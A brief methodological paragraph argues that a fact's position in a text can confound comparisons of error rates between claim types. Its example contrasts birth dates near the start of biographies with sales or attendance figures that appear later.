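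A fact's position in a text can be a confounder. Biographies usually begin with a date of birth, while figures such as sales or attendance tend to come later. If researchers take claims from long texts and find more errors in these figures than in birth dates, position may explain part of the difference, so it should be one of the labels on each claim.
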